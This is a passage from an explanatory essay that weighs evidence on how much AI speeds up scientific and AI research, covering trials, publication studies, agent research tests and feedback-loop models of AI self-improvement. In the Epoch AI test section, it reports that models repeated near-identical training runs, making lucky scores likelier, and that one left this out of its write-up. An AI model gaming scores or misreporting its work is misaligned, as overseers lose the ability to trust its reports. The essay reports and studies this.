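The paper was convincing partly because its numbers looked plausible. The reported gain was smaller for patents than for materials, and smaller still for products, as one would expect if each later stage had its own bottlenecks. But anyone can produce plausible numbers from a theory. Forecasts made in late 2024 and early 2025 may still include the paper's numbers secondhand.

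The withdrawal leaves open whether AI helps in materials laboratories. The closest estimate from real laboratories is for AlphaFold 2, whose users submitted over 40% more new protein structures. But these users chose for themselves whether to use it, so the tool may not account for all of the increase.

### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the tool, so the keenest or most productive people do not all end up in one group. Researchers have not yet run large trials with working scientists, but they have run trials with people who do related work.

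In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a study with 573 participants, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems outside their skills. Those who had ChatGPT and some training in using it scored higher than the control group on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. Afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT, so their new ability depended on having the tool. A biologist in the same position might analyse an experiment without waiting for a statistician, but might not notice if the analysis was wrong.

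*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Research and commercial employees developed ideas for new products, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Taken literally, this would double the number of projects a company could start. However, the experiment measured the quality of proposals, and the company would still have had to develop and test the products.

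The trial most relevant to surveys of time saved involved only 16 people. In early 2025, METR had experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer when they could use it, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI programming tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people's ability to judge their own speed has probably improved much less. A saving of seven hours out of 52 is 13%, which is well within the error those programmers made.

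OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the first wave drew more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 researchers, and that the company chose the first 10,000 by lottery. The lottery gave OpenAI a good opportunity to run a large trial, because researchers could compare the winners' later work with that of eligible applicants who lost. But OpenAI planned to open the next round on 23 November, with 50,000 places offered first come, first served. Once many of the losers have joined, the two groups will no longer differ much in access. That leaves about three months for a clean comparison, which is too short for most research to reach publication. Losers could also have paid for ChatGPT or used another company's model in the meantime. The comparison would therefore be better at detecting changes in how scientists spend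 their time than changes in what they discover.

### What happened to programmers

Programmers adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than most scientists, and they leave detailed records of each stage of their work. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A large gain in coding speed can produce only a small gain overall, because programmers also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding went 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before, a 30% increase in releases would imply that coding had been about 36% of the work. This is only an illustration, since 2.8 times (a 180% increase) is the upper end of the estimates and releases vary in how much they contain.

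The same arithmetic applies to Clark's figure from Anthropic. If coding were also 36% of the work there, producing ten times as much code would raise the company's overall output only about 1.5-fold.

Software is also a favourable case because tests are quick and cheap. In laboratory fields, the fast stages would probably make up a smaller share of a project's total time.

### From hours saved to discoveries

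The table puts the main results on one scale.

| People studied | What the researchers measured | Gain as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in Google's survey | Hours saved, by their own estimate | About 1.16 |
| Scientists in OpenAI's survey | Time the same work would take without AI, by their own estimate | 1.9 |
| Climate scientists writing a review | Speed-up, by their own estimate | 2 to more than 10 |
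| Authors who began writing with AI | Preprints posted | 1.4 to 1.6 |
| Natural scientists using AI methods | Papers published | 3.0 |
| Programmers | Coding activity | Up to 2.8 |
| Programmers | Software releases | 1.3 |

The table has no row for discoveries, and the numbers higher up don't measure them directly. Saved hours lead to more papers only if scientists spend them on research rather than checking. More papers may contain more findings, but they may also contain the same findings split into smaller pieces, or weak results that scientists wouldn't have written up before. Brand's study of the physics and mathematics archive found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper, so it doesn't suggest that each paper now contains more.

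Gains to individual scientists can also exceed the gain to science. Journal space, grants and readers' attention are limited, so a scientist who publishes more with AI may take some of these from a colleague who publishes less. If AI only determined which of them reported a result first, the winner would have a longer publication list, but nothing more would be known. Comparisons between AI users and non-users, like the one by Hao and colleagues, would still count the extra publication as a benefit of AI.

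A good idea can still be far from a discovery, as an example from microbiology shows. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some bacteria spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to an AI system called Co-Scientist. Google DeepMind, which built the system, says it proposed five possible explanations within two days, and that the first matched his team's. Penadés thought it would have saved them years.

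The AI's list might well have saved Penadés's team the years they spent on wrong ideas, if they had received it at the beginning and believed its first answer. They would still have needed the experiments to confirm that answer. Penadés could recognise it immediately in 2024 because his team had already done those experiments. At the beginning, the team would have had five explanations to test and no reason except the AI's ranking to start with the first. Nobody has counted how often such lists put the right answer first, which a laboratory would need to know before relying on them.

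### What gains from tools imply about AI researchers

These studies measure people who still do most of the thinking in their research themselves. MacAskill, Moorhouse and Amodei assume AI that does nearly all of it, so the figures of 1.16 and 1.9 should not be read as early progress toward the tenfold gain in the century claim.

By Amdahl's law, the gain stays limited as long as people have to do part of the work, so most of the increase comes when AI takes over the last tasks. If AI had taken over 13% of the work, the gain would be a factor of 1.16, whether AI was going to stop there or take over the remaining 87% within five years.

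Arithmetic went through a similar change. In the early twentieth century, observatories and engineering firms employed people to do long calculations, and mechanical desk calculators made each of them a few times faster. A careful study of those workers would have measured that speedup correctly, but it would not have predicted what electronic computers would do, because electronic computers did not need a person to enter every step.

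Small gains from tools are therefore weak evidence against the claim, though they are slightly relevant to its timing. If AI were about to replace researchers, scientists would probably be handing over whole projects already, but in September 2026 almost none of the requests in OpenAI's programme were of that kind. However, habits change slowly, and scientists may not ask for something that last year's models could not do. The publication studies are even weaker evidence about timing, because the preprints that Kusumegi and colleagues collected end in June 2024, before developers released the first reasoning models.

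Large gains would not confirm the claim either. If OpenAI's next survey found a fivefold gain, it might mean that AI had become very good at the tasks scientists already give it, such as coding and writing. AI that helps with most tasks could still be a long way from doing all of them. Experiments would take as long as before, and scientists might just report a longer backlog.

Better tools also provide a one-time gain, but the forecast requires continued growth. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, a century of progress in ten years requires total research effort to double every year. Even if the 1.9-fold gain that ChatGPT users reported were real and extended to every researcher and task, it would provide slightly less than one year of that growth, and nine more doublings would have to follow.

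The shift in bottlenecks is the finding most relevant to how much AI could speed up research. If AI has freed only a few hours a week and 41% of scientists already have more untested ideas than before, laboratories seem to have little spare capacity to test the ideas of a million AI researchers. That supports the economists who expect slow steps to hold research back. It isn't conclusive, because a very large number of AI researchers might find better experiments or cheaper ways to run them, whereas scientists with a few extra hours can do little about a shortage of equipment.

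Repeating the same survey would reveal more than any single result. If scientists reported saving seven hours in 2026, fourteen in 2027 and thirty in 2028, AI would be taking over their work quickly even if the exact figures were wrong, because similar people probably misjudge in similar ways each time. Codreanu and colleagues call their study a first snapshot and plan to continue. They could also ask how long the average hypothesis waits for a test. If the hours saved and the wait both grew every year, scientists would be doing other work faster but taking longer to find out whether their hypotheses were right.

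## How close AI systems are to replacing researchers

As long as people do part of the thinking in research, the gain from AI is limited, however many chips an AI company buys. Once AI can do all the thinking, that limit disappears, and a company that doubles its chips doubles its supply of researchers. The century claim therefore depends heavily on research parity, the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers.

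Computing power is probably not the main obstacle to parity. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the work of 20 million researchers, twice as many as the world has. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and OpenAI needs many of those chips to serve its customers. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even so, parity could come soon after the first AI that can do a researcher's whole job.

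### Tests of whole research projects

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could invent something new in AI research. According to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models each got 3,000 hours on AI chips to develop a new method of post-training, the training that follows a model's main run. The researchers compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced the human method.

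GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a more generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and seems to have copied earlier techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Sol didn't mention this in its write-up and Fable mentioned it only in passing, so the researchers had to check every result.

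Newer models had probably been trained on the human paper but still could not match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments. AI therefore seems to have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

The standard was demanding because the human method was a published success, and many human teams given the same chips would also have fallen short. Fable 5 may also have been at a disadvantage because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

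Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI on questions that human researchers had just answered. Two teams had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made them public. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a central question from each paper, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and time on AI chips to write papers of their own. Members of the original teams then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

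The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

One question was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. The agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the human paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

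The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kapoor and Narayanan, both prominent sceptics of rapid AI progress, helped run this study, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possible sources of bias. When they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, the AI failed in much the same way. But the study covered only two questions, which is a very small sample.

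Later models also fell short on more ordinary research work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. They concluded in October that AI could not yet automate the organisation. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

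### Why AI can prove theorems but not finish these projects

These failures are surprising, because AI agents settled several famous mathematical problems in the same year. The main difference is probably in how an agent can check its work. It can easily check a proof with Lean, and a wrong proof will fail however many times the agent resubmits it. When an agent repeats a training run, the score sometimes improves by luck.

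In Kirgis and colleagues' test, the agents had to decide which experiments would answer the question, how much data was enough and when to abandon an approach. No program could check whether they had abandoned an approach too soon.

The same pattern appears within AI research. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which agents trained a small language model faster than the human baseline, a task scored by a single number. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

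Resources may also explain part of the contrast. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents and a new model on the Navier–Stokes problem, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had $3,000 per project and an older model. However, the agents running on Opus 4.8 did not spend the money they had. Selective reporting may make AI look more reliable than it is. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to AI research favour successes, which makes it hard to generalise from them.

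A general lack of creativity is a less convincing explanation. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduced a code that a specialist considered completely new. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also began with reasonable ideas, similar to the human teams' first attempts. The agents were much worse at judging which ideas deserved more work and at finding new approaches when the first ones failed.

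Developers might be able to train this judgement into AI systems by rewarding research that AI reviewers rate highly, since the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human graders. But both papers were bad, so the test could not show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research before other fields. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital, that much of it has clear measures of success, and that AI companies have detailed data on how their own staff do it. The table lists company figures cited by Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and The Decoder.

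| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code written by AI | From a few per cent to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 |
| Anthropic | How often AI made better research decisions than people | From 50% for 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 |
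| Anthropic | Staff productivity with AI, by their own estimate | About fourfold, April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run AI for coding | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Tokens generated per researcher | More than doubled with GPT-5.6 |

Most of these figures measure how much the companies use AI, which is easier to count than how much faster their research goes. If AI completed 26% of the work and the rest took as long as before, people would get at most 1.35 times as much done. A larger gain would require AI to speed up the work that people still direct.

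In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. That month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### When the feedback loop sustains itself

In the software feedback loop, better algorithms produce better AI, which finds even better algorithms. Improvements get harder to find over time, so progress keeps accelerating only if each one increases research effort by more than enough to offset the added difficulty.

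Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI must increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have each grown about threefold a year, so effort must grow as fast as efficiency to maintain the pace. A 1% gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if that gain in score raises research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% per point.

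One estimate of the actual gain per point comes from comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

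Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People are poor judges of their own speed, as METR's 2025 trial with programmers showed. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2 to 4% per point. Faster researchers also do not speed up research in proportion, because they need chips for experiments. By one estimate, experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

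But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If productivity had risen 1.3-fold over the first eight points and threefold over the last eight, the recent gain would be about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, though they haven't measured it directly.

The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that were right and research effort still grew threefold, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough.

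Newer models can be used to test the condition. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the index in October 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. To meet the 15% threshold, the eight-point gain would have to make Anthropic's research about three times as productive.

### How fast the loop could run

Chan and colleagues consider what would happen once AI had taken over all AI research. They use the same kind of equation as MacAskill and Moorhouse, but assume that research effort grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, A. The equation becomes

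growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months for the first doubling of software quality, and each later doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

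A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress 2.6-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's value of 0.75 implies only a 1.7-fold speed-up. If λ were 0.75 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about two and a half years. In two of the three areas, the 90% range of estimates also includes values at which the loop would fade out.

These calculations leave out the time and chips that experiments and training need. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks, while a large training run can last three months or more. Developers would have to make training faster or rely on improvements that don't require a new run.

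### What the loop would change about the century estimate

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario leaves out the software feedback loop and still gives more than a century's worth of progress in a decade. Their aggressive scenario, which includes the loop, gives more than twice as much.

The conservative scenario assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year after training runs stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements brought much larger gains in large training runs than in small ones. If new improvements also depend on larger runs, their gains will shrink once the runs stop growing. That would weaken both the scenario and the feedback loop.

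Amodei's argument does not depend on the loop either, because he expects experiments and other outside limits, rather than a lack of intelligence, to hold back biology once powerful AI exists.

The loop could matter more for when the decade begins. If AI research went ten times as fast, abilities that would otherwise take developers five years to build might arrive in six months. Whether this brings the decade forward depends on which abilities improve. AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, programming and proving theorems, where computers can check the results, but remain poor at planning a study in biology. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. The acceleration could also stop early. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

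### When AI might match researchers

People who expect AI to match researchers within a few years often cite METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. Clark (2026) notes in *Automating AI Research* that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. In May 2026, he gave a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

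Chan and colleagues reach a similar date by extending the trend, which suggests that AI could complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. A six-month project takes about 1,000 working hours, which is a little over six doublings from 12 hours. The length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Six doublings would take about a year and a half at that pace, or three and a half years at the earlier pace of one every seven months.

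Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

Task length is an incomplete measure of research ability because it counts completed tasks, while much of research is deciding which tasks are worth doing. Kirgis and colleagues' agents worked for six days and still made poor decisions about what to try. A success rate of 50% is also too low for work in which failures are hard to notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

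Some members of the team behind the NeurIPS test think AI is unlikely to improve itself into a runaway superintelligence soon. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of chips and training data among the things that could slow automation. Local opposition to data centres could also limit computing power; it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Owen and Bye consider AI "far from automating AI R&D", but say recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

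Much of this disagreement is about how quickly AI will learn to do work that no program can check. Those who expect AI to match researchers soon think it will gain the judgement it lacks through larger models and better training, as it gained other abilities that sceptics thought were far off. Doubters reply that developers have no quick way to reward good judgement, because human experts need days to assess a paper.

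AI could also match AI researchers years before it matches biologists. An agent can often test a new algorithm within hours, while biological experiments give slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Tests like the one with the NeurIPS papers could measure this gap. Any laboratory with an unpublished result could give an AI the research question, let it request experiments, and compare its answer with the laboratory's.
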